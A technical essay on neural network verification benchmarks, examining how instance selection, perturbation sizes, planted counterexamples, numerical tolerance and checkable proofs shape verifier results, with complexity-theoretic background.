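Wan and colleagues ran MIPVerify on the same images at several perturbation sizes, and its run time kept rising even when ε exceeded the radius of most images. MIPVerify solves an optimisation problem whether the instance is verified or falsified, and a larger ε makes more neurons unstable, so the tool probably gains little from counterexamples that an attack would find at once. The expected fall in solve times far above the radius therefore depends on the tool having a good attack.

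The traffic-sign benchmark in the competition has a similar design. According to Ladner and colleagues, its proposers picked three images for each of three networks and wrote a specification for each image at perturbation sizes 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A counterexample at one size is also a counterexample at every larger size, so the choice of sizes largely determines the counts. If an image has a radius between 1 and 3, four of its five instances are violated. α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the 45 instances, or four fifths, which would fit a radius between 1 and 3 for all nine images, although other combinations give the same total. With sizes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3, the same networks would have had mostly true properties.

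In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) deliberately placed instances close to the radius. For each wrong class, they solved an optimisation problem to find the smallest perturbation at which that class scores as high as the correct one. The smallest of these values is r*, and any ε slightly below it gives an instance that certainly holds. They ran five verifiers on 31 such instances, with a limit of 600 seconds.

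| Verifier | Proven, of 31 | Average time, including timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 126.9 s |
| nnenum | 24 | 136.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242.4 s |
| Marabou | 19 | 228.9 s |
| PyRAT | 19 | 98.9 s |

All 31 properties hold, but no verifier proved them all. PyRAT's average time implies a total of about 3,066 seconds, enough for at most five timeouts, so at least seven of its 12 failures ended early with an error or a wrong verdict. Troxell and colleagues report that several verifiers claimed a violation when ε was 0.999 times r*, and they blame numerical tolerances for many of the wrong claims. If all seven of nnenum's failures were timeouts, they account for 4,200 of its 4,219 seconds, and its 24 proofs averaged less than a second. Setting ε close to the radius therefore doesn't make every proof slow, but it may have prevented nnenum from completing some proofs that it would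 otherwise have found almost immediately.

Features other than distance from the radius also make instances hard. Troxell and colleagues measured four, including how loose interval bounds are, what share of the neurons is unstable, and how many input directions affect the margin. In one family of constructed networks, the slope of the margin did not vary in their samples, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. The last 16 instances of an older benchmark on handwritten digits had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest. In their data, a high share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when only a few input directions affected the margin.

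The radius does help explain why VeriNet mostly completed proofs on König's MNIST networks and mostly found counterexamples on the CIFAR-10 ones. König used the same perturbation size for both, which was below the radius of most MNIST images in the solved set and above the radius of nearly all the CIFAR-10 images. With a smaller perturbation size, the same verifier would have produced more proofs on the CIFAR-10 networks.

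### How proposers pick competition instances

Several proposers describe their selection methods in the report by Ladner and colleagues. The likely effects below follow from the methods.

| Benchmark | Selection | Effect on counts | Effect on solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | drops images that an attack breaks or that simple bounds verify | almost no violations, fewer proofs | slower proofs |
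| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | drops images that CROWN verifies, keeps some with counterexamples | fewer proofs, a larger share of violations | slower proofs |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | adjusts the specification until a simple attack fails | fewer violations | slower violations |
| TLL (lattice networks) | draws output limits at random | more violations, according to the proposer | many immediate violations |
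| Challenging certified training | samples by earlier run time | more unknowns | slower overall |

For ViT, the α,β-CROWN team started from the CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 1/255. It removed every image on which PGD found a counterexample with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and every image that a method similar to CROWN could easily verify. It then kept 100 random images for each of two networks. This filtering explains why no tool found a violation and why α,β-CROWN left so many instances unsolved. Falsified and verified times can't be compared on this benchmark because it has no falsified instances.

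On CIFAR-100, the same team filtered out only the images that plain CROWN verifies. It kept instances with counterexamples, around 18% of the benchmark, so that the benchmark could expose unsound tools. α,β-CROWN falsified 33 of the 200 instances (16.5%), close to that share. CROWN is also the first bound that SuperSimple computes, so the filter had removed every instance this step could prove. SuperSimple's second step, α-CROWN, is stronger and might have proven some of the rest, but it proved none. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on these large networks. The filter therefore explains much of why SuperSimple verified no instances, but perhaps not all of it.

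A filter like this can change the apparent gap even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier runs on 1,000 images. It finds 100 counterexamples in 0.5 seconds each, proves 600 properties with its first bound in 1 second each, and proves the remaining 300 by branching in 50 seconds each.

| | All 1,000 images | After dropping the 600 easy proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations | 10% | 25% |
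| Median time for a violation | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Median time for a proof | 1 s | 50 s |
| Ratio of the two medians | 2 | 100 |

Both ratios are correct for the instances they describe. The ratio of 2 is more relevant for checking ordinary images, and the ratio of 100 is more relevant for comparing branching methods.

The filter for ml4acopf works in the opposite direction. Its networks predict solutions to a power-grid planning problem, and the specifications limit how far a prediction may violate physical and technical constraints. The proposers varied the size of the input perturbation and the permitted violation, testing each setting with PGD, until this simple attack failed. SuperSimple, which also relies on PGD, found no violations. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six, and four other tools found three. These six are a useful sample of violations that a simple attack misses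 in networks not trained to hide them. They are only 9% of the 69 instances, so this type of violation barely affects the competition's totals.

The proposer of the TLL benchmark, which contains networks with two inputs and one output, says that his method favours counterexamples. He draws a random output limit that is about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range, and picks the direction of the inequality at random. If the limit is inside the range, the network has outputs on both sides of it, so the property always fails. If the limit is outside the range, the property fails half the time, and then every allowed input is a counterexample. About three quarters of the instances, or 24 of 32, should therefore be violated. However, five tools agree on 12 violations and 20 proofs. Independent draws would produce 12 or fewer violations less than once in 100,000 attempts,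 so the instances in use were probably not generated as he describes.

Kaulen chose the instances for the benchmark on certified training directly by run time. He sorted the instances from his 60,000 preparatory runs of α,β-CROWN into four groups: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. For each of the six networks, he sampled two instances from each of the first two groups and three from each of the others. Timeouts were 5% of the original runs but make up 18 of the 60 instances in the benchmark, or 30%. A median solve time on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects how many instances he took from each group.

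The sampling also depends on one tool, α,β-CROWN. An instance that it failed to solve in 1,000 seconds may be easier for a verifier with different methods, so the selection slightly disadvantages α,β-CROWN, though it still solved the most instances. SuperSimple found as many violations as α,β-CROWN, so the violations probably came mostly from the group with solve times of up to 10 seconds, which supplied 12 instances.

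safeNLP involves no filter for difficulty. Its proposers generate variations of a sentence, turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains them all. The size of the box depends on how much the variations differ and not on what the network can tolerate. SuperSimple's attack broke every specification known to be violated, so many of these boxes probably extend well beyond the point at which the first counterexample appears.

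### How much of the difference the filters explain

SuperSimple came much closer to the winner on violations than on proofs. If filters against easy proofs caused this difference, it should shrink without the four benchmarks whose proposers removed easy proofs or reduced their share: ViT, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and certified training.

| Benchmarks | Violations, as a share of the winner's | Proofs, as a share of the winner's |
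|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 85% | 27% |
| Without the four filtered benchmarks | 84% | 35% |
| Without those four and safeNLP | 61% | 33% |

Removing the filtered benchmarks raises SuperSimple's share of proofs by 7 percentage points and leaves its share of violations almost unchanged. Removing safeNLP as well reduces the difference between the two shares to 27 points, mainly because the remaining violations are harder. Filters against easy proofs therefore explain a small part of the difference in counts, and the easy violations in safeNLP explain a larger part.

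These rows can't correct for the perturbation sizes in the other 19 benchmarks. If the proposers of those benchmarks had chosen smaller input regions, SuperSimple would have proven more properties and found fewer violations. Its shares of the winner's results could have risen or fallen, because the winner would also have had different instances to solve. Measuring this would require running both tools on the same inputs over a range of perturbation sizes.

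### Counterexamples that are hard to find

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual pattern. It was designed to contain instances whose properties are known to be false but that no attack can easily falsify. A verifier that reports such an instance as verified must contain an error.

Zhou and colleagues plant the counterexamples during training. They start with random inputs and labels, and for half of the inputs they choose a random perturbation that will produce the counterexample. Each entry of the perturbation has an absolute value between 0.98ε and ε, so the counterexample lies near a corner of the allowed box.

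One part of the training loss pushes the network to score the wrong class higher at the planted point, and it becomes zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Without this cap, the lead would keep growing, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The other part is adversarial training, in which PGD searches for counterexamples and the network learns to classify them correctly. The two goals conflict, and teaching the network to classify one perturbation correctly often made it misclassify an earlier one again. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds together.

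After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each planted instance with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. They kept only the counterexamples that neither attack found, which left 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks.

They also measured how isolated these points are. In a network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance from a planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. A cube extending this far in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the allowed box. The region of counterexamples may be larger, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting a region the size of this cube. A gradient-based attack does no better if the margin slopes towards the region only very close to it.

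If no counterexample exists closer to the original input, the robustness radius of these instances lies between about 0.98ε and ε, so the false properties in SoundnessBench use an ε just above the radius. Raising ε would not necessarily make them easy, because difficulty also depends on the size of the region of counterexamples, which could stay just as small while the box around it grows.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a 100-second limit. On networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting verified 45% of the 40 ordinary instances and falsified none of the 36 with hidden counterexamples. Most of the other verifiers also falsified none of the 36.

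The competition's version has 60 instances on two networks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed it. The 2026 results were:

| Tool | Falsified | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 |

Five tools each verified 14 instances, while the number of violations they found ranged from 0 to 45. SuperSimple proved 11 properties with simple bounds and missed every violation that the others found. On most other benchmarks, its attack found nearly as many violations as the winning tool, but it proved far fewer properties.

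α,β-CROWN may have benefited from its team's knowledge of how the counterexamples were planted, since teams can tune their tools for each benchmark. But Vibecheck found 39, and its developers had no part in proposing the benchmark, so inside knowledge isn't necessary. Vibecheck also finished ahead on this benchmark, because α,β-CROWN lost points for one incorrect result.

SuperSimple never splits an instance, while the two tools that found the most violations do. Splitting can help because it shrinks the allowed box or simplifies the network, which gives the search more starting points close to the counterexample. Splitting is probably not the only reason for the differences, since CORA also splits and found no violations.

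These networks are synthetic and were trained to defeat attacks, so the results don't show how common hidden counterexamples are in practice. The six violations that SuperSimple missed in ml4acopf show that hidden counterexamples also occur in networks where nobody planted them. If they are common, the competition's counts understate how many properties are false, and its falsified times cover only the violations that a tool could find.

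### The same property on a harder network

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes existing instances harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. The set of counterexamples therefore stays the same.

A small example shows how such a rewrite can work. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1.4 + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3).

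The inputs of both neurons are always positive, so both are stable and simply pass on their inputs. The margin is 1.4 + (x + 2) − (x + 3) = 0.4 everywhere, and a linear bound proves the property at once. Now replace the first neuron using the identity

ReLU(x + 2) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which holds for every x in the allowed range. The function is unchanged, but ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both unstable. With the linear relaxation from earlier, the best bound is

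ReLU(x) ≥ x/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2,

which gives m(x) ≥ 0.4 + x/2 − (1 − x)/2 − x = −0.1. The verifier can no longer prove the property without splitting. A split at x = 0 restores the exact value of 0.4 in both cases, but a network with many rewritten neurons may need many splits.

Such a rewrite has little effect on an attack, which evaluates the same function and follows the same gradients except at the points where a new neuron switches on or off. Each step takes a little longer because the network is larger.

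The competition's benchmark has 120 instances, some taken from older benchmarks and some rewritten, and the rewritten ones have time limits three times as long. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, verifying 96 and finding violations in the other 24. Seven tools found all 24 violations, but the number of instances they verified ranged from 9 for n2v to 96. SuperSimple, also among the seven, verified 28.

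This is a better comparison than most because the rewriting barely changes how difficult the violations are to find. But it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributes, since the totals combine original and rewritten instances, and some of the originals were already hard to prove. SuperSimple verified 39% of the true properties in ACAS Xu, one of the four sources, compared with 29% here. Comparing each tool's results on the original and rewritten versions of each instance, with the same time limit for both, would separate the two effects.

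## Can a verified verdict be checked as a counterexample can?

In the competition, the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a verified verdict comes with nothing to check. Some verifiers can produce a proof that a separate program can check. These proofs are far larger than a counterexample, and the competition doesn't require them.

### Running the network on the submitted input

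The organisers recompute the outputs of every counterexample because some tools omit them from their files or give different values. They check that each input lies within the allowed set, run the network with a standard program called ONNX Runtime, and test whether the outputs break the property.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and different machines may add them in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the verdict on an input whose margin is almost zero.

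*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), a message to the competition's mailing list, said that some inputs broke the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published one set of results with no tolerance for numerical error and another with a small tolerance. SobolBox has far more errors in the second set, probably because the looser check accepted more counterexamples and so exposed more false proofs.

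A tolerance can also make a correct proof look false. If x varies between −1.49995 and 1.49995 in the small network with margin m(x) = 1.5 − |x|, the smallest margin is 0.00005, so the property holds. The input x = 1.5 has a margin of 0, but it lies 0.00005 outside the allowed range. A check that tolerated input errors of up to 0.0001 would accept it as a counterexample and count the correct proof as refuted.

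Ladner and colleagues object to earlier tolerances for this reason. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, which rules out x = 1.5. The counterexample was correct if its outputs also broke the property exactly. If they missed by at most 0.0001, it was classed as "correct with tolerance", which earned full points but couldn't refute another tool's proof. The input x = 1.49995 would fall into this class, so a tool that submitted it and a tool that proved the property would both earn points.

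The SAT ReLU benchmark shows how a search could end up in this class. Its networks encode logic formulas, and a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. Any other value makes the network's second output positive, but the specification requires that output to be at most 0. An attack that stops at 0.99999 instead of 1 may narrowly miss this condition.

The new rule doesn't remove the problem entirely, because ONNX Runtime also rounds and its output can differ from the exact mathematical result. The organisers specified the version of ONNX Runtime, but they ran each tool's counterexamples on the type of machine that its team had chosen. So two teams on different machines could, in principle, submit the same borderline input and receive different classifications. A tool can also avoid a penalty for a false proof if rounding makes the only known counterexample narrowly fail the condition.

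### What an invalid counterexample costs

Agate received 955 of the 1,135 penalties in the 2026 regular track. It lost 143,250 points, at 150 per penalty, and gained 2,540 from its 254 proofs. The result tables count a negative total on a benchmark as 0, and Agate's total was negative on every benchmark where it appears in the results, so its overall score was 0. Without the penalties, its proofs would have been worth about 80 points in the final ranking, still the lowest score.

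Agate's verdicts on most of these properties were probably correct. It received 661 penalties on safeNLP, where the winner found 662 violations, and 17 on the Collins Aerospace networks, where the winner found 17. These counts fit its developer's explanation that a bug corrupted the counterexamples after the search had found them. The organisers score the submitted input, so a tool that finds a real violation but outputs it incorrectly loses points.

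The bug doesn't explain every penalty. Agate received 15 penalties on the power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, where α,β-CROWN had proven 62 of the 69 properties. At least eight of the penalties were therefore for properties that α,β-CROWN had proven, and Agate can only have received those for claiming a violation. If the proofs are correct, Agate had no valid counterexample to write down.

For other tools, the cause of a penalty is often unclear, because the tables count invalid counterexamples, missing counterexamples and refuted proofs together. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP could be any of these. The difference matters because users can easily spot an invalid counterexample by running the network, but may not notice a false proof.

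### Verified verdicts without evidence

A "verified" verdict stands unless another tool refutes it, so a tool can earn points without offering any guarantee. In 2026, SobolBox earned points for 204 "unsat" answers from its unsound method. They were worth about 224 of its 450.8 points in the final ranking. The other tools' results allow a partial check:

| Benchmark | SobolBox "unsat" answers | Properties α,β-CROWN proved | Instances α,β-CROWN left open |
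|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 115 | 139 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1 | 45 | 0 |

On the four benchmarks without open instances, α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample to every property it didn't prove. An "unsat" from SobolBox on any property with a counterexample would have drawn a penalty, and SobolBox received none. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right, so are all 195 of SobolBox's answers on these benchmarks. On cGAN, SobolBox received two penalties, and eight of its nine accepted answers match α,β-CROWN's proofs. The ninth is for the instance α,β-CROWN left open, and the totals don't show whether it is right.

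An unsound method can therefore give many correct answers, but its record on one benchmark does not reliably predict its record on another. For example, SobolBox gave hundreds of false proofs on safeNLP in 2025. In 2026, it gave no "unsat" answers on that benchmark.

ACT's 200 claimed proofs on the vision transformers, 77 more than any other tool reported, are harder to assess. They gave ACT the full 100 points for the benchmark and reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5. As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds. This check can reveal an error in the bounds but can't prove them correct.

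Neither SobolBox's unsound method nor ACT's large lead shows that any particular answer is wrong. All 200 vision transformer properties may hold, since a strong attack had already failed on nearly all of them. The competition has no counterexample that would refute any of ACT's answers and no checkable proof that would confirm one.

Rounding can also make a proof false. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin and the rounding error is larger than that, the true margin may be negative. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness for CPUs but not for GPUs. In 2026, PyRAT ran on a machine with both.

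Benchmarks with known answers can expose some false proofs without relying on other tools. Edoardo Manino generated the SAT ReLU instances from 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, so he knew every correct verdict in advance. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers in scoring. This would help with synthetic benchmarks, but nobody knows the correct answers for most image classifiers.

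Unchecked verdicts also matter outside the competition. Engineers can prove that a whole system with a neural controller is safe using an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how the Vehicle language can connect these provers to neural network verifiers. The theorem prover currently accepts results from Vehicle and the verifier without checking them, so a false "verified" could invalidate an otherwise fully checked proof.

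### What a checkable proof contains

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou, a verifier that solves systems of linear equations and splits cases on unstable neurons, to produce proofs. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce evidence for an "unsat" answer. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf, where a branch ends, contains a short list of numbers that proves no counterexample exists in that case.

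The small network with two hidden neurons shows what those numbers do. Let f₁ = ReLU(x) and f₂ = ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The margin is m = 1.5 − f₁ − f₂, and a counterexample would need m ≤ 0. The proof first splits at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron passes on its input and the second outputs 0, which gives the equations

m + f₁ + f₂ = 1.5 and f₁ − x = 0.

The leaf stores the multipliers 1 and −1. The checker multiplies the first equation by 1 and the second by −1, then adds them:

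m + f₂ + x = 1.5.

In this case m is at most 0, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at most 1 and can't equal 1.5, which rules out a counterexample here. For x ≤ 0 the neurons swap roles and the same two multipliers work, so the whole proof consists of one split and four numbers.

Whenever a set of linear equations with bounds has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some multipliers prove this. Finding them takes computation, but Marabou can collect them while it solves the equations. Checking them needs only multiplication and addition, and Isac and colleagues point out that avoiding division makes the arithmetic more stable.

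The checker also has to confirm that the tree starts from the right network and specification, and that every split covers both possible states of the neuron. If a branch is missing, the remaining leaves could all be correct, but the missing branch could still contain a counterexample.

Verifiers tighten the bounds on their variables many thousands of times. Storing a separate justification for each step would take too much memory, so Isac and colleagues keep only one list of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. They update a list whenever its bound improves. Some improvements follow from the ReLU function and not from an equation. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records these steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts only lemmas that follow from a fixed list of rules.

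### Size, overhead and checking time

Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks. Marabou reported "unsat" on 113 of the 180 instances. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 12,900 per proof.

An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations, one for each hidden neuron and each output. If every leaf stored a multiplier for each equation, an average proof would contain about 4 million numbers, while a counterexample contains five. An actual proof could be smaller, because some leaves need only the name of a variable with contradictory bounds. It could also be larger, because splits add equations and lemmas take up space.

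Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the instance. An overhead this small would barely change the gap between falsified and verified solve times. However, Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, including some meant to make it faster, and the 5.7% doesn't include any resulting slowdown. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so checking the proof wouldn't catch errors in that step.

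The checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million leaves, spread over 16 of the 113 proofs. A proof with one bad leaf is incomplete, so 14% of the proofs failed the first check. Isac and colleagues then passed the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed in less than 20 seconds per case that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right in these cases, even though its evidence was faulty. Relying on this repair means trusting cvc5 as well, unless cvc5 supplies a proof that the checker can insert into the tree.

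Later work tries to make proofs smaller. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), verifiers typically record many intermediate lemmas, which makes proofs extremely large and slows the checker. The second row below shows the savings from the paper's best minimization method.

| Method | Proof size | Added running time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isac and colleagues, on ACAS Xu | about 12,900 leaves on average | 5.7% on average | usually much less than solving |
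| *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, compared with proofs that were not minimised | 37% to 82% smaller | 7% to 20% | 30% to 88% less |

Whether minimisation saves time overall depends on how long checking takes. This estimate assumes that the added time is a share of the verifier's running time and that someone checks the proof once. With the most favourable figures, minimisation adds 7% to verification time and cuts checking time by 88%, so it saves time overall if checking the original proof takes at least 8% as long as verification. With the least favourable figures, 20% and 30%, checking must take at least two thirds as long. Smaller proofs also use less memory, and the time saved grows if several people check the same proof.

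Another approach is to prove the property on a simpler network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a self-described work in progress, develops a framework for this. The simpler network has to allow for everything the original can do, so a complete proof must show both that the property holds for the simpler network and that the simplification is valid.

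In the small example, we can replace the sum of the two hidden neurons with a single value s between 0 and 1. This is valid because the upper lines of the linear relaxation bound ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by 1. The margin is then 1.5 − s, which is at least 0.5, so the proof needs no split. On a large network, a good simplification could remove many leaves, but a crude one may no longer satisfy the property, and the verifier would then have to refine it.

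Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, also record the search as a tree in which each branch fixes whether certain neurons are on or off. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, argue that tools with more than 20,000 lines of code will inevitably contain bugs. A format based on these activation patterns suits many verifiers, because most of them split on neurons however they compute bounds.

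How much a tree stores affects the size of the proof and the time needed to check it. If the tree for the small example recorded only the split at x = 0, it would be shorter, but the checker would have to find the multipliers 1 and −1. For a large network, the checker would have to solve a system of linear equations with bounds at each leaf, or do something equivalent. Storing less moves work from the verifier to the checker and makes the checker a more complicated program to trust.

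Even a simple checker can contain errors. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is open to the kind of rounding errors that the proofs are meant to catch. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes a second checker, written in the functional language Imandra, which allows exact arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is correct. Exact arithmetic is usually slower, so users have to choose between speed and certainty.

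The organisers' longer-term goal is to require proofs for "unsat" answers, which would change which verdicts earn points. SobolBox's 204 "unsat" answers would earn nothing, because sampling can't produce a proof, and neither would NNV's probabilistic ones. Tools that rely on bound propagation would need to record why each bound holds, while Isac and colleagues designed their method for verifiers that solve linear equations. The organisers already describe the cost of running every tool on rented machines as high, and they would also have to pay to check thousands of proofs.

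## What does the measured gap say about the worst-case theory?

Every falsified instance has a short certificate, while some verified instances probably have no short one. This conjecture about certificate length doesn't imply that tools take longer to verify an instance than to falsify one, so measured solve times are poor evidence for or against it.

### Certificates for both verdicts

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is such a question, and the obvious certificate is the counterexample. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that real numbers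 don't work as certificates without a bound on the size of their representation. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves such a bound, which an earlier argument had left out.

A different certificate avoids the problem by listing which neurons are on and which are off. The list takes one bit per ReLU neuron, or 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. The network is linear once these states are fixed, so a checker can decide in polynomial time whether some allowed input produces them and breaks the property.

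Katz and colleagues state that the question is also NP-complete, which means that every other question in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for all networks would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The 2021 paper proves that the question is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications.

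The opposite question, whether a network is safe, is coNP-complete, so its "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, no proof format with a polynomial-time checker has polynomial-size proofs for all safe networks.

None of this shows a gap between the two worst-case solve times. Suppose a program finds a counterexample to every unsafe instance of size s within a known limit of T(s) seconds. If it has found nothing by then, the instance must be safe. Conversely, suppose a program confirms every safe instance within T(s) seconds. Any instance still open after that is unsafe, and the program can find a counterexample by fixing the neurons one at a time. It sets the first neuron to "on", switches it to "off" if the "on" case is safe, and continues with the next. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes at most 300 runs, followed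 by solving one system of linear inequalities.

In the worst case, finding violations and proving their absence are about equally hard for exact methods. Attacks are fast because they don't guarantee finding a counterexample within any time limit. A counterexample is a short certificate, but it can be hard to find, as the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench show.

### Turning a formula into a network

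The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the kind of translation that proves NP-hardness, starting from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some true/false assignment to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

According to Ladner and colleagues, Edoardo Manino generated random formulas with v variables and c clauses, where v ranges from 2 to 100 and c from v to 5v. Each formula becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. A counterexample is an input that gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

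The description doesn't give the weights, but a network with exactly this many neurons can work as follows. Each clause gets one neuron,

h = ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals),

where a variable counts as x and its negation as 1 − x. If the inputs are 0 or 1, h is 1 for a false clause and 0 for a true one. The first output is y₁ = 1 − (sum of all h), so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Each variable gets two more neurons,

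ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals x up to ½ and 1 − x beyond it. This is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output, y₂, adds these terms up.

Take the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C):

| A, B, C | Clause neurons | y₁ | y₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | counterexample, formula true |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | first clause false |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | second clause false |
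| ½, ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | not a true-or-false assignment |

The network needs a second output because of the case in the last row. If every input is ½, the literals of every clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ is 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula, and only y₂ rules this input out.

It also explains why proofs are difficult. The upper line of the linear relaxation for ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so in the relaxed network x − ReLU(2x − 1) can be 0 for any x. The input with ½ everywhere then satisfies both conditions, and the verifier has to split into cases. In the case x ≤ ½, the condition y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 0, and in the other case it forces x to be 1. Each split sets one variable to false or true, so branch and bound becomes a search through truth assignments.

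In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances, each with a time limit of about 100 seconds. NNV and n2v solved only the 50 with satisfiable formulas. This looks like the difference between NP and coNP, since satisfiable instances have short certificates and these two tools found no proofs for the other 50. But the benchmark can't confirm or refute a hardness theorem.

The theorem is about how worst-case time grows with instance size, so it sets no limit on how fast a fixed set of 100 instances can be solved. A program with a stored table of the 100 answers would solve the benchmark instantly. Exponential growth can also go unnoticed at these sizes. If a tool needs 0.1 × 1.02ᵛ seconds for v variables, it takes 0.7 seconds for 100 variables and more than a year for 1,000. The four perfect results are therefore compatible with exponential growth. The 50 proofs missing from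 NNV and n2v also don't rule out a fast method that neither tool uses.

The two halves of the benchmark may also differ in ways other than satisfiability. Large random formulas with fewer than about 4.3 clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable. Unless Manino corrected for this, the unsatisfiable formulas have more clauses per variable than the satisfiable ones, or very few variables.

### Does the hardness depend on exact weights?

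Hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, so the hard instances might disappear if those weights changed even slightly. Soltanalian (2026) tests this idea mathematically in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. An adversary chooses a network with base weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and constant receives a random error with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

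Soltanalian's construction uses four neurons per clause. Three compute ReLU(ℓ − ½), one for each literal ℓ, and enter the output with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(mean of the literals − 1/3) and enters with weight −1. At inputs of 0 and 1, a true clause contributes 1/3 no matter how many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes 0. When every input is ½, a clause contributes −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so this network doesn't need a second output to exclude fractional inputs.

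The proof then relies on a known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment makes every clause true from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For 600 clauses, the network's largest output is 200 for the first kind of formula and at most 180 for the second. The specification requires the output to stay at or below 190, so the first network is unsafe and the second is safe, with a margin of at least 10 either way.

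Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses. For 600 clauses, the bound on the average shift from the noise is about 5.4, and the probability that the noise changes the verdict is at most e⁻⁷⁵. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, a randomised program could therefore solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which few theorists believe is possible.

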